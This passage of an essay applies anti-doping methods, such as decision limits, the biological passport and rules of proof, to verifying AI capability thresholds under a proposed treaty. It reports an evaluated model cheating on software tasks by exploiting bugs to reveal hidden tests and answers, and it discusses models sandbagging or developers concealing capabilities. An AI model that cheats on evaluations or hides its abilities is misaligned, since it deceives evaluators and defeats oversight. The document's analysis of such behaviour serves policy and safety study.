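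The decision in Quigley's case resolved doubtful wording against the shooting federation, which had written the rule it was trying to enforce, on the principle that whoever writes a rule should bear the consequences of unclear drafting. OpenAI wrote the rule it was accused of breaking, so the same principle supports the stricter reading. If a court instead applied the case mechanically and resolved doubt in favour of the accused, OpenAI would benefit, and a company could protect itself by writing vaguely.

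Under a treaty, the states would write the thresholds together. They should let a developer ask the expert body for a binding interpretation before release. OpenAI published its clarification alongside the model, when it already had an interest in the answer.

### When a company cannot rule a danger out

Some AI findings have no close counterpart in doping. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed its threshold, but said it could no longer clearly rule that out, as it had for earlier models. In July 2025 OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

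The doping rule and the precautionary rule differ only when the evidence is unclear:

| Evidence | Doping rule for threshold substances | Precautionary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly above the threshold | Finding against the athlete | Safeguards required |
| Unclear | Negative | Safeguards required |
| Clearly below the threshold | Negative | No safeguards required |

Given the hypothetical doubling threshold for biology and the evidence from Hong and colleagues' trial, an evaluator using the doping rule would clear the models, while one using the precautionary rule would require safeguards.

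Sport has some milder precautions. If a concentration is above the threshold but within the margin for measurement error, the laboratory reports a negative result and advises the organisation in charge to consider targeted testing of the athlete, who is not penalised. An athlete can be provisionally suspended before a final ruling, but only after the A sample has tested positive.

The two fields have good reasons to treat doubt differently. A four-year ban takes up much of an athlete's career, so anti-doping authorities accept missing some dopers to avoid banning innocent people. Adding safeguards to a model costs money and annoys some customers, but the developer can remove them later if further tests are reassuring. If a treaty requires developers to stop training altogether, a mistake does much more harm, and the case for acting on doubt is weaker.

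The two rules also give developers different incentives. Under the doping rule, uncertainty would help the accused developer, so it would prefer a small, noisy test. Under a precautionary rule, uncertainty leaves the developer with the burden of safeguards, so it gains from paying for a better test.

Anthropic and OpenAI made these findings about their own models and bore the consequences themselves. A rival government's evaluator would bear none, and an evaluator who had barely tested a model could truthfully say they could not rule out a danger. A treaty should therefore accept a precautionary finding only from an evaluator who has completed the minimum elicitation effort. The evaluator should state what result would lift the finding. The finding should trigger safeguards but never a penalty, and it should lapse after a fixed period unless the evaluator renews it with new evidence.

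### Counting computing power instead

Negotiators might prefer to count the computing used in training instead of measuring capability. Inspectors can calculate this from the number of chips, their speed, how long they ran and how fully the developer used them. Two inspectors with the same records should get nearly the same total, without having to elicit the model's capabilities. A developer can also estimate the total before training starts, so a duty could apply from the first day of training.

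The European Union's AI Act treats heavy use of computing in training as a trigger for review. Once training passes 10^25 operations, or the developer knows that it will, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer can argue that the model is an exception and does not pose the systemic risks the law addresses. If the Commission disagrees, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less computing as posing systemic risk.

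This method is weak because models trained with equal computing can differ in ability. Better training methods can produce the same ability from fewer operations, and a small model trained on a stronger model's answers can acquire some of its skill with little computing. The training total also excludes the computing used to run the model, although AISI found that this can lengthen a time horizon several times over. A model with a low training total is therefore not necessarily safe.

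Sport also uses a measurable substitute for something it cannot observe. Under the 2026 rules quoted in the South African Institute for Drug-Free Sport's *Duoasma Inhaler*, an athlete may inhale up to 1,600 micrograms of salbutamol in 24 hours, and no more than 600 in any eight-hour period. Laboratories infer whether the inhaled dose was too high from the concentration in the athlete's urine.

The concentration of salbutamol in an athlete's urine is an unreliable guide to the dose. Fitch's *Does the urinary concentration of an inhaled beta‐2 agonist always reflect* (2019) reports that the International Olympic Committee adopted the threshold after a study not designed for that purpose. At least 25 athletes have exceeded it, some of them on permitted doses. Medical Xpress' *Study points to the futility of urine tests for salbutamol doping* (2018) describes research that found such wide variation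 between people that a single urine sample, taken at an unknown time after the dose, cannot show how much someone took. The current limit therefore leads authorities to accuse some innocent athletes and miss many violations.

WADA deals with the first kind of error by letting the athlete rebut the presumption, normally through a controlled study showing that a permitted dose can produce the same concentration in that athlete. The British cyclist Chris Froome exceeded the limit at the 2017 Vuelta a España, and the authorities closed his case without a penalty just before the 2018 Tour de France. WADA accepted that a controlled study could not realistically recreate the conditions of the race. Smith, in *Froome adverse analytical finding*, notes that the cycling union seems simply to have accepted Froome's own account of his dose.

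A developer that tried to rebut a presumption based on compute would face a similar difficulty, because it would have to show that its model lacks an ability, and a low test score is weak evidence of that. The rebuttal would bring back the dispute over capability that counting compute was meant to avoid. The presumption would still be useful, though, because it would put the burden of proof on the developer, which has the checkpoint, the logs and the money for testing.

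The amount of computing used in training works well as a trigger for registering a checkpoint and allowing inspectors to test it. It should not replace the capability threshold, because a model trained with less computing could cross that threshold without setting off the trigger. The treaty's expert body would need a power like the Commission's to bring in such models.

### How sport draws a line around measurement error

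WADA does not report an athlete whose result is only just above a threshold, because the true concentration might be below it. The decision limit allows for this:

decision limit = T + 1.645 × u

Here T is the threshold and u is the largest standard uncertainty (the standard deviation of the measurement error) that WADA permits a laboratory at that concentration. If errors are normally distributed, only 5% of measurements fall more than 1.645 standard deviations above the true value. A laboratory whose result exceeds the limit can therefore be at least 95% confident that the true value exceeds the threshold.

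For salbutamol, T is 1.00 microgram per millilitre and u is 10% of that, or 0.10, so the calculation gives 1.00 + 1.645 × 0.10 = 1.1645. WADA rounds this up to two significant figures, in the athlete's favour, which makes the decision limit 1.20 micrograms per millilitre. If the true concentration is exactly 1.00 and the uncertainty is the maximum permitted, the chance of a result above 1.20 is about 2%.

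These figures come from WADA's *Izšķiršanas robežas apstiprinātā eksogēno sliekšņa vielu daudzuma noteikšanai ar analīzes metodēm* (2020), the Latvian version of the document that applied from April 2021. The German Sport University Cologne's *Decision limits for doping substances* lists the next edition, TD2022DL, as the one in use in 2026. LawInSport's *WADA releases four laboratory technical documents for 2022* describes a change in how laboratories report drugs found together with other substances, but the formula stayed the same.

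Three details of the procedure matter for AI:

- WADA uses the permitted uncertainty and not the laboratory's own. A very precise laboratory cannot lower the limit for its athletes, and a laboratory whose uncertainty is above the maximum may not report a finding at all.
- For drugs with a concentration limit, the B sample only has to confirm which drug is present. It does not have to exceed the limit again, so random error in a second measurement cannot overturn the first.
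- If the laboratory finds salbutamol together with a drug that can hide others, such as a diuretic, the limit falls away under the 2021 document. Any concentration then counts unless the athlete has a medical exemption for the salbutamol.

The third detail suggests that an AI treaty could deny the margin for error to a developer that had trained its model to score low. The margin protects honest parties from bad luck, but this developer would have caused the error itself.

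The limit is also exact. WADA gives the example of a urine sample with 216.7 nanograms per millilitre of the cannabis marker. Because the urine is unusually concentrated, the laboratory raises the limit from the normal 180 to 216. It then drops the decimal from its result, as the rules require, and gets 216. This does not exceed the limit, so the result is negative. The limit is not a natural boundary, but every accredited laboratory would reach the same answer.

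Some AI tests could adopt this formula directly. Suppose a treaty sets the threshold at 50% success on a pool of tasks. With 100 tasks, the standard error is five percentage points, so the limit is 50 + 1.645 × 5, or about 58.2%. A model would need at least 59 successes to be found over the threshold. With 400 tasks, the limit would fall to about 54.1%. By fixing the number of tasks, the treaty would also fix the permitted uncertainty.

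### The eight-hour threshold with real data

Time horizons are harder to measure. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

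METR normally counts a run with cheating as a failure. It also calculated the results with such runs counted as successes and with them discarded.

To compare these results with an eight-hour threshold, an evaluator needs a lower bound that the true horizon exceeds with 95% confidence. METR's published intervals are two-sided, which leaves 2.5% on each side, and they are very lopsided. One approximation uses only the lower side, on a logarithmic scale, because errors in a time horizon tend to multiply rather than add:

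lower bound = h × (L / h)^(1.645 / 1.96)

Here h is the estimate and L is the lower end of the 95% interval. If cheating counts as failure, this gives 11.3 × (5 / 11.3)^0.839, or about 5.7 hours.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | METR's estimate | 95% interval | One-sided lower bound | Shown to exceed 8 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | about 5.7 hours | No |
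| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | about 17 hours | Yes |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given | not calculated | Not calculated |

The verdict changes with the scoring rule, even though the model and its answers are the same. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as robust. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

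Each scoring rule has some justification. METR has a good reason not to give credit to a model that cheats, because the model has not shown that it could do the task honestly. But counting the run as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task, which is a strong assumption about a model that found a quicker way. Discarding the run avoids assuming that the model could or could not do the task, but it removed all of METR's data for several of the long tasks that matter most. If the threshold concerned hacking, the cheating itself would be evidence of hacking ability.

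The best solution is to fix the bug and run the task again. Until then, a treaty could require each kind of claim to hold under the scoring rule least favourable to it. An accuser would have to show a horizon above eight hours with every cheating run counted as a failure. A developer claiming a horizon below eight hours would have to show it with every cheating run counted as a success. On METR's figures, neither side could do this, so the result would be unclear.

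With an unclear result, GPT-5.6 Sol would need no safeguards under the doping rule but would need them under the precautionary rule. The precautionary rule would require them however METR treated the cheating, because the interval extends to 40 hours even when cheating counts as failure.

The uncertainty also pushes the decision limit far above the threshold. With the lower-side uncertainty in METR's first estimate, the limit for an eight-hour threshold would be about 16 hours, twice the threshold, whereas salbutamol's limit is only 20% above its threshold. A model with a true horizon of 12 hours would usually get an estimate below the limit. To lower the limit to about 11 hours, METR would have to halve its uncertainty, which would take roughly four times as many independent tasks. Long tasks would help most, but they are also the most expensive to build.

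METR based its overall judgement on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, not on the horizon. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks, and therefore did not believe that the model met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. WADA similarly compares an athlete's growth hormone with a reference population. Such a comparison can show that a model is not unusual, but a typical model can still be dangerous if the whole field has moved past a dangerous level.

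### Two challenges to the growth hormone limits

CAS has already had to decide whether a statistical threshold was reliable enough to find an athlete guilty of doping. In January 2011, the Estonian cross-country skier Andrus Veerpalu gave a blood sample that exceeded WADA's limits for growth hormone. The body produces several forms of the hormone, but the synthetic drug contains only one, so an injection raises the ratio between forms that the test measures.

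WADA wanted limits that only about one in 10,000 undoped athletes would exceed. A reference group of a few hundred people will probably not contain such an athlete, so statisticians had to fit a curve to the group's results and extend it beyond the observed values. METR does something comparable when it estimates a time horizon longer than most of its tasks.

The International Ski Federation banned Veerpalu for three years, but CAS overturned the ban in March 2013. The panel accepted that the test was sound and said many factors suggested he had used growth hormone, but it found that the federation had not proved the limits were reliable. It criticised the exclusion of some data, the small samples and the lack of information about the statistical distributions that WADA's scientists had fitted.

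Patrik Sinkewitz, a German cyclist, tested positive for growth hormone in February 2011. A German tribunal cleared him in 2012 because it doubted the same limits, and Germany's anti-doping agency appealed to CAS. By the time CAS ruled in February 2014, WADA had commissioned further statistical work on the limits, and CAS was satisfied that they were reliable. It banned Sinkewitz for eight years because this was his second doping offence.

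The two results are compatible. Veerpalu won because the accuser had not supplied enough evidence for the limit, and that evidence could be improved. Drafters of an AI treaty should expect the same sequence. A panel may reject a threshold's statistical basis in one case without discrediting the test, as long as the expert body can publish better data and apply the revised limit in later cases.

Veerpalu's challenge also shows why an evaluator should publish how it excludes data. A dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol would also be about data exclusion, since the estimate rises from 11.3 to 71 hours when METR drops the runs with cheating.

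### Whether AI tests could be presumed valid

The Code now makes a challenge like Veerpalu's harder. Duffy and colleagues note that the 2015 Code, the first edition after his case, was also the first to mention decision limits, in its rules on presumptions. Under Article 3.2.1 of the 2027 Code, an analytical method or decision limit is presumed scientifically valid if WADA has approved it after consulting the relevant scientists, or if it has been peer reviewed.

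New Zealand's text of the article, in the Sport Integrity Commission's *Proof of Doping*, lets an athlete challenge the presumption in two ways. The athlete can argue that the conditions for it were never met, for example because WADA did not consult anyone, or can prove that the method is invalid even if they were met. If WADA requests it in a case before CAS, the panel must appoint a scientific expert to help it judge the challenge.

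Minimum reporting levels are even better protected from challenge. Under the official comment on the article, an athlete cannot dispute WADA's choice of level or argue that the true concentration might have been below it. WADA treats these levels as a concession to athletes, since without them any trace would count.

The ski federation lost because it could not reproduce the science behind WADA's limit, and the presumption protects an accuser from losing that way. The argument for the presumption holds only if people with no stake in the result tested the method before the dispute began.

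Few current AI tests could meet such a condition. Someone would have to show that independent evaluators get similar results from the same checkpoint, that the margin of error is known, and that the test can detect models that hide their ability. METR has said that its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are not robust, which would be enough to defeat the presumption for that measurement. But the same suite may be adequate for a model that has a two-hour time horizon and does not cheat. The expert body should therefore approve a test only for a stated range of scores and conditions, and results outside that range should lose the presumption.

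Approval of an AI test would also have to expire, because the test weakens when its questions or answers become public, as happened with Epoch AI's Erdős problems. Mass spectrometry, by contrast, still works after athletes have read about it. An approval should probably last no more than a year without new tasks and a new check on the results.

Peer review alone is sufficient under Article 3.2.1 but would not work well for AI. Reviewing a paper can take as long as a model stays at the forefront, so a published method may have been tested only on older systems. Approval by the expert body, with public consultation and a published record of the data, would be more useful.

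The presumption should cover the claim that a test measures what its protocol describes, with the stated margin, but not the claim that a model above the threshold is dangerous. The states make that judgement when they set the threshold, just as WADA decides what goes on the Prohibited List. A developer that thinks the threshold is wrong could petition the expert body to change it for future models, but could not use that argument to avoid a finding.

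There is not yet a method to approve for measuring a model's effect on novices in a biology laboratory. Until there is, a panel would have to hear all the evidence in each case, and the accuser would bear the burden of proof that the ski federation failed to meet.

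## The biological passport and evidence from a record over time

Some doping leaves no banned substance for a laboratory to find. An athlete can add red cells before a race by putting back their own stored blood. EPO disappears from urine within days, but the extra red cells it produces last for weeks. The Athlete Biological Passport tracks an athlete's blood values over time to help catch such doping. A record of a developer's earlier models might similarly help when a new model scores low on every test.

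### Limits from the athlete's own history

WADA's *International Standard for Results Management* sets out the passport procedure that applies from 1 January 2027. The passport has parts for blood, steroids and growth hormone. The blood part mainly tracks haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, and a score that combines haemoglobin with the percentage of red cells that are young. A transfusion raises haemoglobin and slows the production of young red cells, so the score rises.

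Software called the Adaptive Model predicts a range for each new value on the assumption that the athlete is healthy and clean. It starts from what is normal in the population and adjusts the range as the athlete's own results come in. This is Bayesian statistics, in which new data update a starting estimate. A simplified version predicts the athlete's personal average like this:

m = (μ/τ² + n·x̄/σ²) / (1/τ² + n/σ²)

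Here μ is the population average, τ is the spread between athletes, σ is the normal variation within one athlete, and x̄ is the average of the athlete's n results so far. The 99% range for the next result is:

m ± 2.58 × √(σ² + 1/(1/τ² + n/σ²))

Suppose, for illustration, that haemoglobin averages 148 grams per litre among male athletes, with a standard deviation of 8 between athletes (τ) and 5 within one athlete (σ). Before a new athlete's first test, the expected range is about 124 to 172. After five tests averaging 140, it narrows to between 127 and 155. A result of 160 would then raise an alert for this athlete, though it would be unremarkable for someone with no previous tests.

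WADA sets the range so that a clean athlete's result falls outside it no more than once in 100 tests. It uses a stricter 99.9% range for runs of up to five recent values, which can look abnormal together even if no single value does.

An alert is weak evidence by itself. A clean athlete who gives ten samples has nearly a 10% chance of at least one alert on a single marker (1 − 0.99^10). WADA therefore uses the alert only to start a review.

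### From an alert to a charge

The review has six steps:

1. A passport management unit sends the record to an expert, who does not know whose it is. The expert calls it normal, suspicious, likely doping or a likely medical condition.
2. If the expert chooses "likely doping", two more experts review the same data without knowing the first opinion. All three must agree for the case to go on.
3. The unit compiles a full file on the samples, and the three experts write a joint report.
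4. If they still agree, the organisation responsible for the passport notifies the athlete, hands over the file and the report, and asks for an explanation.
5. The same experts reconsider the record in the light of the explanation. By this time they probably know who the athlete is.
6. If they again agree unanimously, the organisation charges the athlete and must provisionally suspend them.

To conclude "likely doping", the experts must find either that doping is highly likely and a natural or medical cause unlikely, or that doping is likely and such a cause highly unlikely. They do not have to work out how or when the athlete doped. A tip, for instance, can lead them to review a passport that has raised no alert, but they must then find doping highly likely and a natural or medical cause highly unlikely.

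If the experts disagree, the unit marks the passport as suspicious and recommends more tests. The organisation can still combine the passport with other evidence to prove that the athlete used a banned substance or method.

The case of Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater, shows why the medical explanation matters. The International Skating Union banned her for two years in 2009 because of her abnormal blood values, although she had never failed a drug test, and CAS upheld the ban. Doctors later diagnosed her with an inherited blood disorder, and Germany's Olympic confederation consulted experts, who concluded that it could explain the values. Her case predates WADA's present review procedure, but experts can still only weigh the causes that someone thinks to look for.

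### Expected and measured capability

A treaty body could keep a similar record for each developer. For every registered checkpoint, the record would include the amount of computing used in training, the scores on a few fixed tests, and a measure of how well the model had learned from its training data. Before testing a new model, the body would use the record to predict a range for its score.

A score outside the range would not prove a violation. A score below it could mean that the evaluator elicited too little of the model's capability, that the model was sandbagging, or that the training had gone badly. The inspectors should respond with a larger elicitation budget and train the model on correct demonstrations. A score above the range could point to unreported training, leaked test answers or a new method. The inspectors would then need to see the computing records and check the test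 questions for leaks.

Training compute alone would predict a model's capability poorly. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI, short of time, focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. A prediction from compute would have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, the weaker model.

Another reason for caution came in December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and some with far fewer. He attributed much of the recent progress in AI to better algorithms. His remarks are reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

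Better training data matters too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training about 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes about 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, training was about 44 times as efficient in 2025 as in 2019. The experiments used at most 10^19 operations, a tiny fraction of what a leading model needs, so the figure may not hold at that scale. But if a treaty body left such gains out of its predictions, it would see every competent developer drift above its expected range.

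### What OpenAI published in November 2026

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published this measure for the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use it to set common limits.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how the loss is calculated. The model sees part of a text and assigns a probability to the token that comes next. The loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities. A loss of 0.99, roughly GPT-3.5's figure, corresponds to a typical probability of 37% (e^−0.99). GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, or 40%. OpenAI says its models began producing important new mathematics at about 0.76, or 47%.

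Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR article. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and spending on computing, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work.

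Outsiders can compare the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves but not their heights (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*), because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. A passport can work despite this limitation, because it compares each athlete mainly with their own past.

But outsiders cannot check the numbers, because OpenAI measured the loss on part of its private codebase and has not released the models as they were at the end of pretraining. Its plot also omits training compute, which Raschka would have liked to see, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from larger training runs.

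The series may not be consistent either. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, how its models split text into tokens, and that it is unclear whether the figures correct for this. The researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

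Microsoft has shown that a shared test is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's test set and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies split text in the same way, so the figures are directly comparable. For other companies, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested reporting the loss per byte of text:

bits per byte = loss / (0.693 × average bytes per token)

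If two models both have a loss of 0.80 per token, but one uses tokens of four bytes on average and the other tokens of three, their losses are 0.29 and 0.38 bits per byte, so the first model predicts the text better. A treaty body could keep a secret collection of text and measure every registered model on it in bits per byte.

### Why loss does not predict capability well enough

Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. He published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI's.

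Some of his figures appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A passport based on loss would have predicted about the same score for GPT-4o and o1, so o1's extra 15.5 points would have raised an alert. But the gain was legitimate, since OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering. Altitude training can likewise raise an athlete's haemoglobin legitimately.

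GPT-4.5 is an example of a low score. It had the best loss of the four models but did not get o1's reasoning training. If that training had added the same 15.5 points, GPT-4.5 would have scored about 152. This is a rough estimate, and Epoch AI points out that such training is harder on larger models. But the estimate would have given inspectors a reason to ask how much more the model could do with further training. That training counts as elicitation if it fits the treaty's budget.

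IT之家 also reports that Kaplan warned a limit on loss would be easy to game and might push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Developers would have less reason to game loss, though still some, if a treaty body used it only to decide where to look.

### April to September 2026

A treaty body would have reached different conclusions from three records of the same period. In the first, Epoch AI's public index, the best score rose by about 5 points in 133 days, close to the 5.1 to 5.5 points expected from its trend of 14 to 15 points a year. If scores typically vary around the trend by two points, the 99% range for the rise would have been about 0 to 10.5 points. The index would have given the treaty body no cause for alarm.

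Over the same months, the best score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 0.5% to 62.7%. The odds of success increased more than 300 times, from about 1 to 199 to about 1.7 to 1. The new score would have fallen far outside any range based on the earlier scores and triggered an alarm.

OpenAI's loss would also have raised an alarm. Based on figures from Cotra and colleagues, it would have fallen by about 0.008 in 133 days at the old rate, but it fell by about 0.057 at the new one. OpenAI didn't publish the data until November, so a treaty would have to require such figures as soon as pretraining ended.

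Converting the loss into a predicted score would have made things worse. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. At that rate, a fall of 0.057 predicts a rise of about 20 points, four times the rise Epoch AI's index recorded. A treaty body that trusted this formula would have suspected the developers of hiding 15 points. The formula is more likely at fault, because it is based on two models and two different versions of the index.

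The calm record and the alarming one were both accurate. A broad index combines many abilities, so a jump in one of them moves it less. A narrow test can jump because the models improved at that kind of task or because developers started working on it. Epoch AI found a similar disagreement in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. Several of its measures showed faster progress around the time reasoning models arrived, but one based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, did not. WeirdML gives models five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that recent training had not focused on.

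A treaty concerned with specific dangers should therefore track a few narrow abilities, such as cyberattack, and keep the broad index as background. Each extra measure adds false alarms. With 20 independent measures and a 99% range for each, a model has about an 18% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. The body could keep that chance near 1% by using a 99.95% range for each measure, but it would then miss more of the smaller changes.

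The record also needs consistent test conditions. WADA leaves a marker out of the Adaptive Model's calculations if mistakes in collecting, transporting or analysing the sample affected it. Because Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score depended so heavily on the harness, a change of harness could easily look like a change in the model. The evaluators would have to rerun older checkpoints with the new harness before comparing scores.

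### Few developers, changing quickly

The main objection to an AI passport is that its statistics depend on conditions that AI does not meet. WADA can learn what is normal from thousands of athletes, and a healthy adult's blood changes little from year to year. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, and their models are supposed to change. OpenAI's published loss series covers 13 models in about four years. The two lines that Cotra and colleagues fitted require estimating four quantities, which leaves at most nine data points' worth of information about normal variation. Having so little information widens a 99% range by about a quarter, even before accounting for the chance that the trend may change again.

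A developer could also shape its record by releasing improvements in small steps to produce a smooth curve, just as an athlete who knows the limits can take small doses to stay within them.

The reply is that sport created expert review because the statistics cannot decide a case. Experts can consider a new training method or a change in computing, just as they consider altitude or illness. They can also look at evidence that no formula includes.

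This reply justifies inspections but not accusations. Suppose developers hide an ability in one model in 20, and a large gap appears in 60% of those models and 10% of the others. Among 200 models, ten would have a hidden ability. Six of those ten would show a large gap, and so would 19 of the other 190. Only six of the 25 models with a large gap, or 24%, would have a hidden ability.

Experts may also be worse at judging AI models than at judging blood profiles, because they have seen few confirmed cases of concealment in models. In the auditing game, the blue team compared Yew's expected and measured capability and wrongly suspected it of concealment, even though the team had full access to the model.

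Requiring all three experts to agree would protect honest developers but miss many real cases. If each expert recognised concealment 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three would recognise it only 51% of the time, while at least two would do so 90% of the time. A treaty could let two of the three order an inspection, but require all three to agree before they state that the record supports an accusation. Inspections should not require unanimity, because a single expert loyal to the accused government could then block them.

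Anonymous review would work less well than in sport, because an expert could probably recognise a leading developer from its release dates and scores alone. The body should still remove names, but it should rely more on choosing experts without ties to the developer or its competitors.

METR's review of Anthropic from August to October 2026 is the closest example. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German republication of METR's report, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It saw internal figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing, as well as test results for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible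 interpretations, so the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

Even the published part could be read in different ways. A commenter in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph of capability scores with other trend lines and found that a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a moderately steeper trend, also fitted fairly well. An athlete receives the whole file before answering a passport finding. A developer already has its own data, but its government and the accusing state would need cleared experts who could see the same file as the panel.

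### Proof by any reliable means

The passport is one use of a broader rule in Article 3.2 of the Code, which lets organisations prove doping by any reliable means, including admissions, witnesses and documents. In 2005, CAS banned the American sprinters Tim Montgomery and Chryste Gaines for two years although neither had failed a drug test. It relied on testimony from the sprinter Kelli White that both had admitted to her that they used a steroid designed to escape detection.

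An AI treaty should adopt this rule, because testimony and documents can be easier to check in AI than in sport. Nobody can go back and observe an athlete taking a drug, but if an engineer says a checkpoint completed 12-hour tasks in a private test, inspectors can obtain the checkpoint and repeat the test.

A developer's answers to written questions can also help. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a checklist METR gave OpenAI when evaluating GPT-5. OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that its capability measurements were not misleading. Under a treaty, knowingly false answers should count as tampering.

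Tips and documents can be false too. A competitor could invent a story, and someone planted messages in the Moscow laboratory's database to incriminate Rodchenkov. WADA's *International Standard for Intelligence and Investigations* requires organisations to assess how reliable their information is and to look for evidence both for and against the accused. It also requires an investigation when there is "reasonable cause", meaning more than a hunch but less than conclusive proof. The same threshold would suit a treaty body deciding whether a tip justifies an inspection.

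Under the WADA standard, an anti-doping organisation may not reveal a confidential source's identity unless the law requires it or the source agrees in writing. It may also delay sharing information with other organisations if sharing it would expose the source. A source's identity would be harder to protect at an AI company, where perhaps a dozen people know the details of a particular training run. A document or even an inspector's question could reveal who had talked.

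The treaty body should therefore use a tip to choose what to inspect, and request a wide range of checkpoints and logs so that the request does not reveal who gave the tip. It should then base its finding on what the inspectors obtain. This is also fairer to the developer, which can challenge a repeated test but cannot cross-examine an anonymous witness. If the case cannot succeed without the witness, the witness should decide whether to be named.

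After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, staff at other companies would probably want more than a promise of confidentiality. The treaty should override confidentiality agreements for disclosures to the treaty body and state in advance what staff may disclose. Under WADA's rules, discouraging someone from giving information to investigators can count as tampering, and a treaty could apply the same rule to a company that pressures its employees not to talk.

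Insiders who helped conceal a result need a different incentive to report it. The Code allows shorter bans for athletes who substantially help expose other violations, and investigators are supposed to explain this when they notify an athlete of a finding. A treaty could similarly protect engineers from punishment if they reported a hidden result before inspectors found it.

Whistleblowers are hardest to protect when their own government took part in the concealment. Rodchenkov left Russia for the United States before he described the Sochi scheme. A treaty promise of protection would mean little to someone still living under the government they accused, so other member states would have to agree in advance to take in such witnesses and their families.

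## Athletes and states as the accused

A government is a much more powerful defendant than an athlete. It can refuse to appear before a tribunal, stop paying for it or leave the treaty that created it. Athletes have none of these options if they want to keep competing.

### Consent to be judged

Olympic athletes have representatives on some rule-making bodies, but according to *The Court of Arbitration for Sport* (2014), they have no collective veto and must "agree to" the eligibility rules. The European Court of Human Rights examined this kind of consent in *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland*, decided in October 2018.

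The court held that arbitration was compulsory for Claudia Pechstein, a speed skater banned over her blood values, because her only choice was to accept it or give up competing for a living. It found that Adrian Mutu, a Romanian footballer whom Chelsea had dismissed after a positive cocaine test, had not shown that he faced the same choice.

The court accepted that sport benefits from a single specialised tribunal, but held that a compulsory tribunal must offer the guarantees of a fair trial. Most of the judges rejected the claim that CAS lacked independence, but they found that it had violated Pechstein's rights by refusing her a public hearing. In July 2025, in a case brought by the South African runner Caster Semenya, the court added that Swiss judges must review awards from compulsory sports arbitration with particular rigour.

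States are in a different position, because an international tribunal can judge a state only if the state has agreed to it. They can also leave treaties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 during a dispute over its nuclear programme. An AI treaty could require longer notice and keep its findings in force for models registered before the state left. The notice period would have to be longer than a dispute normally takes, or an accused government could leave before the ruling. A year would be too short if cases took as long as Landis's.

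An AI company's position would be more like Pechstein's. Its government would consent to the treaty, and national law would then bind the company to it. The right to a fair hearing under the European Convention on Human Rights covers companies too, so a European developer could challenge a finding made in proceedings where it could not be heard. The treaty should therefore let the developer appear before the panel in its own right, alongside its government. The panel could hear trade secrets in closed session and publish its finding with reasons.

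### How anti-doping deals with governments

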